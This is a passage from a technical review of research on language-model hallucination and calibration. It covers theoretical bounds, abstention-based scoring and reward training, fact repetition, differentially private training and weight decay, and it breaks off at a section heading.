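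### What miscalibration means in the theorem

The theorem is about calibration of the output distribution, whereas the GPT-4 plots show calibration of answers, as Kalai and Vempala point out in the caption to the plots. They present GPT-4 as an illustration of the trade-off, but the plots can't test the theorem.

The proof groups together all statements to which the model gives the same probability and averages their true probabilities. Miscalibration is the share of the model's output that would have to move to match these averages. If 20% of the source is again unseen, a model that only repeats training statements, in the right proportions, has a miscalibration of 20% and makes no false statements. A model that devotes 40% of its output to unseen statements, spread evenly, has the same miscalibration, but nearly 40% of its statements are false. The bound is about zero in both cases.

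So poor calibration of this kind allows a model to avoid false statements but doesn't make it more likely to do so. Whether it does depends on which statements it over-produces. To avoid falsehoods, a model has to favour statements it has seen over those it hasn't, which has little to do with whether it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

### Producing true statements and recognising them

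Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper replaces the counting of rare facts with a more general argument. Imagine a quiz in which each item is equally likely to be a true statement from real text or a plausible falsehood picked at random, and the task is to label it valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as a quiz-taker. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods, and invalid otherwise. Then

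$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of quiz items it mislabels, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of statements above the cut-off in the model's output and the share in real text.

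The proof has two parts, one for each kind of mistake. Each falsehood that the quiz-taker labels valid makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz but more than $1/|E|$ of the model's output, which is more than twice as much. The true statements that the quiz-taker labels invalid make up some share $m$ of real text, and so $m/2$ of the quiz. They all lie below the cut-off, so at least $m - \delta$ of the model's output must also lie below it. At most $|V|$ of the statements below the cut-off are true, and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so at least $m - \delta - |V|/|E|$ of the model's output is false statements below the cut-off. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

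A model that has never seen a person's birthday might generate all 365 dates equally often. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the quiz-taker labels everything invalid and gets half the quiz wrong. The bound is $1 - 1/364$ and the model's real error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.7%.

This argument covers any reason a model might fail to tell true statements from false ones, not just missing data. Old language models that used only the previous two words had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", so they got at least half of such sentences wrong however much text they were trained on. DeepSeek-V3's trouble with counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK may be similar. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better calibration would not have given V3 the right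 answer, but it might have led V3 to abstain.

### Abstention and the scoring of exams

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, contrary to the common claim that it is always inevitable. They describe a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Like the earlier model that could give only Einstein's birthday, it makes no false statements even though its output distribution is badly miscalibrated.

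Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucinations that persist after post-training on tests that give no credit for unanswered questions. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its marking guide, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination.

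Their remedy is the scoring rule described earlier, which deducts more for a wrong answer when the question's confidence threshold is higher. Consider a model with an 80% chance of being right. At a threshold of 50%, a mistake loses 1 point, so answering scores an average of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$ points. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering scores an average of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point, and the model should abstain.

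Earlier researchers had also proposed deductions for mistakes, but mostly without telling the model how large they were. Kalai and colleagues think the model should be told. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model does best depends on the deduction. If each question states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering when it is confident enough and abstaining when it isn't. They call this ability behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

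### Is giving up calibration enough?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, trace hallucination to innovation, the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data, rather than to calibration itself. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a calibrated model facing many unseen facts must innovate, and a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contains no false statements.

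A simple calculation shows why innovation leads to hallucination. Suppose each unseen statement has the same chance $q$ of being true. A model that devotes a share $u$ of its output to unseen statements then has an expected hallucination rate of $u(1-q)$, whether or not it is calibrated. If $u$ is 10% and only one unseen statement in a thousand is true, about 9.99% of the output is false.

Das and Srivastava's bounds also don't weaken as the amount of training data grows, so more data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that continues to innovate. Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't rule this out without the assumption that unseen statements are on average equally common, because its error term then grows with the amount of training data until the bound becomes empty.

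The weakness of both theories is that they assume a model can't tell true unseen statements from false ones. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but useful models should also draw correct conclusions that nobody has written down. The theorem is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust a model's claims about obscure people and events than to distrust its reasoning.

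### Base models over long texts

Good calibration on exam questions doesn't guarantee good calibration over a long text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, the average unpredictability of its own writing under its probabilities, with its log loss, the average unpredictability of human writing under the same probabilities. If those probabilities were accurate, the two would be equal.

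Cao and colleagues tested four families of models with up to 72 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs, using 5,000 examples of each, up to 1,024 tokens long. On human writing, the log loss of the base models stayed constant or fell slightly as the text went on. On the models' own writing, entropy kept rising. They think this happens because a model sometimes produces a token that it saw only a few times in training, and then makes more errors because it has to continue a text containing that token.

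Their explanation, like Kalai and Vempala's bound, uses the share of items that appear exactly once, but here the items are tokens. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, this share shrinks with the number of training examples $m$ in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For computer programs, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut the share by more than half. For the stories, $\alpha$ is about 1.11, so it would cut the share by only a fifth. In experiments, larger models were indeed only slightly better calibrated than smaller ones on prose, and moderately better on code. If facts are distributed like words, the monofact rate will also fall slowly as developers collect more text.

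These findings cast doubt on the claim that pretraining leads to calibration, at least for long texts. Kalai and colleagues' argument requires a model that can rescale the probabilities of whole documents. Cao and colleagues discuss a correction like this that would work in theory, but no computer could carry it out because it involves a sum over every possible text. Still, Kalai and colleagues require calibration at only one cut-off, a much weaker condition than equal entropy and log loss.

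Cao and colleagues also found that the base models tend to be underconfident because their entropy is too high. Earlier research found that errors in the text increase as entropy rises, so reducing these models' confidence further would be the wrong remedy. Instruction tuning lowers entropy, but lowers it too far in the largest models, so this kind of overconfidence seems to come from post-training.

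### Rewarding models for abstaining

In January 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, used the proposed scoring rule as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 4 billion weights, on mathematics problems. They first put a random threshold in each prompt and applied the matching deduction. This failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

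They then had the model state a confidence $p$ with each answer and left the decision to abstain to a separate rule. The reward was

$$R = 2pc - p^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. A model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average if it reports 40%, and −0.09 if it reports 90%.

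Wu and colleagues tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions unlike anything in this training. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE.

| Test and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME, before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| BeyondAIME, reward for right answers only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
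| BeyondAIME, reward for confidence too | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA, before training | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| SimpleQA, reward for confidence too | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |

The SimpleQA results are more interesting, because the model learned no new facts and its accuracy didn't improve. Wu and colleagues report how often each version would either give a right answer or withhold a wrong one if it abstained below 50% confidence. These figures imply that the original model would answer between 80 and 86 of every 100 questions wrongly, and the trained one between 40 and 46, so training roughly halved the number of false answers. AUROC also rose, which means the improvement came from better ranking as well as lower confidence, and rescaling the original model's confidence could not have achieved all of it.

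The trained model still gives far more wrong answers than right ones on SimpleQA, and the paper overstates how well calibrated it is there. The abstract describes its calibration error as on par with those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models. Gemini's error, 0.451, is about the same, but Grok-4's is 0.307, and GPT-5's is only 0.098.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first attempt failed. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of eight answers are right and four are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 1 and −9 at 90%. Both pairs become 1 and −1 after this calculation, so training doesn't penalize mistakes more heavily at the higher threshold.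 Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference in penalties, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, because very large deductions would otherwise have dominated training. After these changes, raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased abstention across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10, and right answers from roughly 55 to 41. The model therefore responds to the threshold, but its 81% accuracy is well short of the 90% requested.

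Both experiments support the view that models give fewer false answers once training rewards them for recognising uncertainty. They are weaker evidence that general methods such as dropout help, because the reward targets confidence or abstention directly. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained with calibration rewards kept stating the same few confidence values, so the reward had little variation to reinforce. Fine-tuning the models beforehand on examples with more varied confidence improved calibration and ranking without lowering accuracy.

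### What trained confidence measures

A model could learn to predict its accuracy in two quite different ways. It might recognise which questions it gets right, or it might only notice how firmly it leans towards one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, and then checked which of the two their estimates followed. For the second they used output consistency,

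$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

Accuracy and consistency differ most when a model is confident in a wrong answer. If it gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one, its accuracy on the question is 1% but its consistency is 88%.

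Training raised the correlation between the models' estimates and their accuracy from 0.04, when the models stated their confidence in words, to 0.73, when Yax and colleagues read it from the models' internal activity. The change of method may account for part of the improvement. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from its training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On those topics, the model was often highly confident on questions that it reliably got wrong, and it never estimated its accuracy at below 25%, the level of chance.

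This matters for abstention because a model that relies on consistency will withhold its guesses but not the errors it repeats consistently. It might abstain when asked for a stranger's birthday, because its answers would vary, and still repeat a popular myth. Yax and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and their training left the models unable to answer questions, so Wu and colleagues' model may have learned something different. But the consistency signal appeared early in training and carried over to other subjects, while the ability to track accuracy came later and did not extend far beyond questions like those in training. That would fit the partial success on SimpleQA.

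A threshold that works on familiar questions may also fail on new ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) trained a component to score a language model's answers, so that software could accept the high-scoring ones automatically. On six datasets that it had not trained on, the component still ranked answers better than seven alternatives did. But the language model's accuracy was only 65% on those datasets, compared with 81% on the familiar ones, so the old threshold let through a larger share of wrong answers. Even with a threshold chosen afterwards for the new questions, only 9.0% of answers could be accepted under the strictest accuracy target.

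Recent commercial models can also be poor judges of their own answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to pick which of several texts a teenager had written and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were significantly more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 reported close to 88 almost every time, so its confidence was almost no help in judging individual answers. Guessing an author's age is an unusual task, and the study didn't measure how often the models abstain or how many factual errors they make.

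## Repeating facts and training for privacy: two tests of calibration against hallucination

Kalai and Vempala's bound does not determine whether a badly calibrated language model makes many false statements or few, because that depends on which statements it produces too often. Two later studies produced one case each. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) repeated a small part of the training data. This concentrated the model's probability on well-learned facts, and in some models false statements became rarer. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained models with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one document. This spread the models' probability over more words, and a larger share of their claims was false.

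If lower confidence alone reduced hallucination, we would expect the opposite pattern. But both teams changed other things besides confidence, and neither trained its models to abstain.

### Film facts in a very simple language model

*PNAS* published Miao and Kearns's study, reviewed by Kalai and Vempala, in February 2026. Its first half uses bigram models, which choose each item in a text based only on the item before it. A bigram model is little more than a table of how often each item followed each other item in training. Miao and Kearns could train thousands of them and knew exactly which statements were true.

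Their facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. To see how such a model hallucinates, suppose it has two shorter training facts, "*Sicario*, Denis Villeneuve, 2015" and "*Dune: Part Two*, Denis Villeneuve, 2024". After writing "Denis Villeneuve", it can't use the title to choose the year, so it picks 2015 or 2024 with equal probability, and half of its statements are false.

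To control the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns gave each true fact a random number of copies and then drew 10,000 training statements from the enlarged collection. The number of copies $X$ followed a Pareto distribution, for which

$$\mathbb{P}(X \ge x) = x^{-\gamma}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

At $\gamma = 1$, about 10% of facts get ten or more copies, but at $\gamma = 3$ only 0.1% do. Raising $\gamma$ therefore makes more facts appear only once in the training data.

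As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The direction agrees with Kalai and Vempala's theory, but their bound implies that a calibrated model trained only on monofacts would hallucinate nearly all the time. The models that hallucinated at a rate of 50% were therefore already badly miscalibrated. Miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate.

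Miao and Kearns then held the training data fixed and altered the finished models. They chose some of the training statements and added one extra count for every pair of neighbouring items in them. In the small example, suppose the *Dune* fact ends up with eleven counts and the *Sicario* fact keeps one. The model now starts with *Dune* 11 times in 12 and writes 2024 11 times in 12, so the share of true statements is

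$$\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^2 \approx 0.85.$$

False statements fall from 50% to 15%, although the model has learned nothing new about either film. It now states the true fact about *Sicario* in fewer than 1% of its outputs, down from 25%. If both facts had a count of eleven, the probabilities would return to their original values.

The real models behaved similarly. Adding counts for 312 statements, about 6% of the training data in that experiment, halved hallucination in some cases and helped most when monofacts were common. When Miao and Kearns added counts for nearly all the statements, miscalibration returned to its original level.

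### Invented biographies in T5 and GPT-2

The second half of the study uses two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, all neural networks that are small by current standards. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned them on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They again used Pareto distributions to vary the monofact rate, this time from 15.5% to 99.8%.

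They measured two kinds of error. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthday is", and checked whether the model's most likely ending was correct. To measure hallucination, they let the model write biographies freely and counted the false ones. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

In the main experiment, the monofact rate was 27.65%. For the last third of training, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times. T5-Small's hallucination rate dropped by roughly 40%, while its miscalibration rose and stayed high. Miao and Kearns claim that the method doesn't harm accuracy because recall ended about as good as it was just before the repetition began. But recall kept improving slowly in a model trained without repetition, so the method did lower recall compared with ordinary training.

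In both sizes of GPT-2, by contrast, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10%. In the T5 models, early repetition made no difference to the final hallucination rate. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Miao and Kearns suspect that architecture explains the difference, because T5 reads its input in both directions and GPT-2 only from left to right.

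This matters because most large language models today resemble GPT-2 in this respect. Yet the paper's conclusion recommends repetition in the final stage of fine-tuning without excluding such models. Its introduction also reports significant reductions in hallucination in six of eight configurations, but the significance test described in the main article compares the distribution of miscalibration before and after repetition, not hallucination rates.

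### Why repetition might help

Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts. Probability would then shift towards statements the model has learned well and away from unlikely ones, where it can't distinguish a true fact seen once in training (a monofact) from a plausible falsehood. The model would therefore write fewer of these unlikely statements. They did find that probability became more concentrated after the repetition. They chose the repeated examples at random, and expect that repeating only monofacts would work better.

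This describes the bigram models well, but it doesn't explain why late repetition backfired in GPT-2. For T5-Small, we could equally give a simpler explanation that doesn't involve overconfidence, which is that the model trained on data with fewer rare facts. If we count the copies as training data, the repeated 5% of examples make up about a third of it, and the monofact rate in the last stage is about 18% instead of 27.65%. Miao and Kearns treat the rate as constant because they calculate it before adding the copies. Timing must matter too, since early repetition did not have the same effect.

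Miao and Kearns measured the calibration of the model's output distribution. They did not compare confidence with accuracy on the recall questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model became overconfident in its answers.

Free writing also leaves the subject open, and repeating facts in training makes a model more likely to write about people it has learned about. A user's question about a particular person fixes the subject. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which also used artificial biographies, tested models on people who were absent from the training data. During training, the models began to hallucinate about these people, which the paper describes as overconfidence about absent or rare facts. Concentrating probability on other people's biographies wouldn't help with such questions. The model would have to detect that it hasn't learned about the person, and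 abstain.

Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They also don't know whether repetition would make a model worse at learning rules, such as those of arithmetic, for which memorising examples is the wrong strategy.

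### How differentially private training works

Language models can reveal private details from their training text. Bu, Wang and Long (2021), in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, mention an attack that recovered a person's name, email address, phone number and home address from GPT-2. Differential privacy protects against this by requiring that the trained model would have been almost equally likely to come out the same without any given example. Formally, let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ by one example, and $A$ a training procedure with some randomness in it. Then for every set $Y$ of possible results,

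$$\Pr[A(D) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in Y] + \delta.$$

A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ means stricter privacy. At $\varepsilon = 2$, one example can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is about 3,000. Ordinary training has an infinite budget.

The standard method changes the ordinary training step in two ways. For a batch of $B$ examples, it first limits each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise $\xi$ to the average:

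$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\Bigl(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Bigr) + \xi\right).$$

With $C = 1$, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. No single example can then move the weights far, and the noise hides the small movement it causes. The influence of a pattern found in thousands of documents can still build up over many steps, but a fact found in one document has almost no influence.

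We might therefore expect a private model to know fewer rare facts and leave them out. Ramesh and colleagues wanted to know whether it would make up false ones instead.

### Private fine-tuning of GPT-J

They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, because its pretraining text is public and contains nothing written after 2020. They could therefore pick Wikipedia articles that the model had not seen, 124 about AI and 231 about science. They mixed these with 20,000 other articles and trained the model to write each article from its title. The AI articles overlapped in subject, so a private model had some chance of learning about a topic such as DeepSeek from several documents.

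They measured accuracy with FactScore, in which a language model splits a text into individual claims and checks each one against a source, here the real Wikipedia article. The score is the percentage of claims that the source supports.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned on other Wikipedia articles only | 30.3% | 52.6% |
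| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

All four decreases under privacy were statistically significant when Ramesh and colleagues treated every generated text as a separate observation. But the models generated several texts on each topic, and these aren't independent. In a stricter test that compared the worst text on each topic, three of the decreases were still significant, but the one between no privacy and $\varepsilon = 16$ on the AI articles was not (p = 0.079).

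Five computer science students also rated claims about AI topics from two models, one trained without privacy and one at $\varepsilon = 16$. Ramesh and colleagues selected 15 articles on which both models had scored at least 50% and 15 on which both had scored less. In the higher-scoring group, the average truth rating was 0.51 without privacy and 0.43 with it, and the source supported 54% of claims without privacy and 32% with it. In the lower-scoring group, the truth ratings were about equal, at 0.18 and 0.17, but support fell from 19% without privacy to 9% with it. The students agreed fairly well with each other but only weakly with the automatic checker, especially about the private model. The scores in the table are therefore rough, although the students' ratings show the same trend.

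The choice of checker also mattered. With a small DeepSeek model as checker, the science scores were 48.6% without privacy training and 46.9% at $\varepsilon = 8$. This gap disappeared when the models wrote with more randomness.

### More false claims, or fewer true ones?

FactScore is a percentage, so it falls if a model makes more false claims and also if it makes fewer true ones. Ramesh and colleagues' own counts show which happened. They grouped claims with the same meaning and counted the groups:

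| Privacy budget | AI, supported | AI, unsupported | Science, supported | Science, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\varepsilon = \infty$) | 1,198 | 1,992 | 2,896 | 2,417 |
| $\varepsilon = 16$ | 1,103 | 2,002 | 2,467 | 2,128 |
| $\varepsilon = 8$ | 1,019 | 2,011 | 2,378 | 2,222 |

On the AI topics, the number of unsupported claims rose by only 1%, while the number of supported claims fell by up to 15%. On the science topics, both numbers fell. The private models' articles therefore contained a larger proportion of unsupported claims, but about the same number or slightly fewer.

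That looks more like a failure to learn than a new tendency to invent things. Fine-tuning without privacy raised GPT-J's score on the AI articles by 4.8 points. With $\varepsilon = 16$ the gain was 0.9 points, and with $\varepsilon = 8$ the score dropped by 1.3. The model fine-tuned only on unrelated Wikipedia articles scored even lower, so the drop doesn't show that private training itself did harm. The private models seem to have learned Wikipedia's style without learning much of the new content.

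For example, the model trained without privacy wrote that AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google, designs molecules, which is wrong but places it in the right field. Both private models described a video game and repeated the same invented details in several texts. They had to write under an unfamiliar title, and they continued with something plausible.

Another experiment supports the explanation based on lost learning. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on fictional facts, such as the capital of an invented country. They kept the clipping constant and varied the amount of noise. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At a privacy budget of about 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass (900 in total), and few facts about a private individual appear that often in any dataset. At a budget of about 13 or below, it learned none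 of the facts, even with 900 appearances.

The main comparison has another weakness, because the private and ordinary runs differed in more than clipping and noise. The ordinary run used batches of 8 examples for 15 passes, and the private runs used batches of 4,096 for 20 passes. The ordinary run updated the weights 384 times as often, although each private update used far more data. Private training needs large batches, but a non-private run with the same batch size would have shown how much the difference in batch size mattered.

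### Private pretraining

Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, was pretrained with a total privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 2$. It scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles. Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without privacy, scored 51.9% and 50.4%. These gaps are much larger than those after private fine-tuning. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 that was probably not trained on them.

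None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training for privacy. Gemma 3 had different pretraining data from VaultGemma. Gemma 2 had the same mixture of data but is twice as large. It scored 49.4% and 50.3%. Training a matched pair would take more computing power than most laboratories have.

### Flatter outputs

Ramesh and colleagues measured how private training affected how widely the models spread their probability across tokens at each point in an article. One measure was the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Another was the effective vocabulary, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy. A model that divides its probability equally among four tokens has an effective vocabulary of 4. Both numbers were higher in the private models, and higher at $\varepsilon = 8$ than at $\varepsilon = 16$.

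They think this flattening may cause hallucination by moving probability onto wrong alternatives, and they tested this by replicating Miao and Kearns's bigram experiment. Each statement combined a person, a food and a place. Of the 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true. They trained on 200 statements. In one version they repeated some of the facts, and in the other they added noise to the whole table of counts and set negative counts to zero.

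Hallucination rose steadily with the amount of noise, because noise adds false counts to a mostly empty table. The table has 1,625 possible pairs of neighbouring items, and 200 training statements can fill at most 400 of them. Noise gives about half of the empty pairs a positive count, so noise with a typical size of 1 adds at least 600 false counts in total, compared with 400 real ones.

In this replication, repeating facts reduced hallucination only modestly, and repeating more facts didn't always reduce it further. Miao and Kearns found that repetition halved hallucination in some of their bigram models, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the details of the data.

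In GPT-J, though, flattening did not always come with more falsehoods. On ordinary Wikipedia articles from its pretraining data, the private models' outputs were also flatter, but their scores hardly changed: 30.4% without privacy, 29.5% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 30.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to flattening that kept the likely tokens in the same order on familiar material but changed their order on new material. They support this by showing that the private and ordinary models' sets of likely tokens overlapped more on familiar articles than on new ones (about 0.71 versus 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1). The difference is modest, and overlap does not measure order. A simpler explanation is that private training reduced learning, which would affect scores on new articles but not on familiar ones, where there was nothing new to learn.

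### Sharpening against flattening

Repeating training examples sharpens a model's output distribution, while private training flattens it, and both can worsen calibration. Sharpening reduces hallucination if it favours true statements, as it must when the repeated examples are true. Repeating false examples would presumably increase hallucination.

Ramesh and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on flattening itself in a side experiment that changed the temperature at which the models wrote. As in temperature scaling, the program divides the scores for possible words by a number, but it then picks each word at random according to the new probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common without changing anything the model has learned. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the score of the model without privacy from 56.3% to 52.6% on the science articles. The DeepSeek checker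 gave a similar drop, from 48.6% to 44.4%.

Making a model less certain of its word choices can increase the share of its claims that are false when it has to answer. Suppose a model gives the correct birthday 60% probability and spreads the rest over other dates. If flattening the probabilities reduces this to 30%, a program that samples from them gives the right date half as often and a wrong date more often. A program that always takes the most likely date gives the same answer as before. One that abstains below 50% now gives no answer, which prevents a possible error.

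This counts against the simple idea that less confident outputs mean fewer falsehoods. It doesn't refute the more careful argument, in which the model abstains when its confidence is low. Ramesh and colleagues did not train their models to express uncertainty or refuse, and say that doing so might reduce the effect of privacy training on hallucination.

### Private training can also cause overconfidence

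A flat distribution over words doesn't mean that a model's answers are underconfident. Bu and colleagues found that private training often made classifiers overconfident, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, confirmed this with pretrained networks on seven image and text tasks. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, private training raised ECE from 0.070 to 0.166, and the network gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%.

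Zhang and colleagues traced the problem mainly to clipping. When they kept the noise but removed the clipping, ECE fell sharply. A small calculation shows how clipping can have this effect. Suppose a network cannot distinguish between a group of examples, 80% of which have label A, and gives them all probability $p$ of being A. Each A example pushes the score for A up by $1-p$, and each of the others pushes it down by $p$. Ordinary training settles where the pushes balance:

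$$0.8\,(1-p) = 0.2\,p, \quad \text{so } p = 0.8.$$

The network is then calibrated. Now clip every push at 0.1. The few wrong examples can no longer push hard enough to restrain the many right ones, and the balance becomes

$$0.8\,(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.1, \quad \text{so } p = 0.975.$$

The network's confidence is 97.5%, but its accuracy is 80%. Temperature scaling largely corrects this overconfidence, and Zhang and colleagues showed how to apply it without breaking the privacy guarantee. Temperature scaling and a related method reduced ECE by a factor of 3.1 on average across the seven tasks.

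Ramesh and colleagues did not measure ECE, so we don't know whether their private GPT-J was overconfident or underconfident. Its probabilities became flatter, but its accuracy on new material was also lower than that of the model without privacy. If accuracy fell further than confidence, the private model was more overconfident despite its flatter outputs.

### Private training is neither dropout nor weight decay

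Private training increases hallucination, but that is not a reason to expect the same of dropout or weight decay. All three make it harder for a network to memorise individual examples, but only private training limits how strongly one unusual example can affect a training step. A network trained with dropout or weight decay can still learn a rare fact if it sees it often enough. Neither method clips gradients, the step that Zhang and colleagues blame for overconfidence.

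Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods side by side on MNLI. Without privacy, weight decay at three strengths lowered ECE from 0.070 to between 0.033 and 0.035, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 86 to 87%. A dropout rate of 0.2 gave an ECE of 0.046, and a rate of 0.3 gave 0.063 but reduced accuracy to 83.8%. Private training had both the lowest accuracy, 82.8%, and an ECE more than twice that of the network with no added regularisation. (Three other rows of their results contain identical figures, apparently by mistake, and are best ignored.)

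Adding weight decay to private training may make little difference to calibration. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) compared private training methods on images of handwritten digits. In the setting with the lowest accuracy, ECE was 3.31% with the optimiser Adam and 3.48% with AdamW, which adds weight decay. This difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

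## Weight decay: a 110-layer image network and later tests

The idea that weight decay reduces overconfidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a 110-layer image network with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger decay improved calibration, even at strengths that made the network less accurate. Later experiments confirmed that weight decay can lower expected calibration error (ECE), but temperature scaling usually lowers it further. Temperature scaling also works less well on networks trained with strong weight decay.

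### Overconfidence in deep image networks

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. They compared an old 5-layer network, LeNet, with a much newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.85%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high and its ECE was 16.53%.

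They then varied one feature at a time. ECE grew substantially as they made a ResNet deeper or wider, although even the smallest versions were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, slightly improved the accuracy of a 6-layer network but worsened its calibration.

Text classifiers had similar problems, with an ECE of 8.02% on sorting news articles by topic. The ECE was below 1% on only two of the datasets, and the networks made very few errors on either. The low error rates partly explain the low ECE, because a network that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than two percentage points on average.

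The finding comes from networks that were modern in 2017, and it may not extend to every later design. Minderer and colleagues argued in 2021 that the image networks of that year were well calibrated.

### The weight-decay experiment

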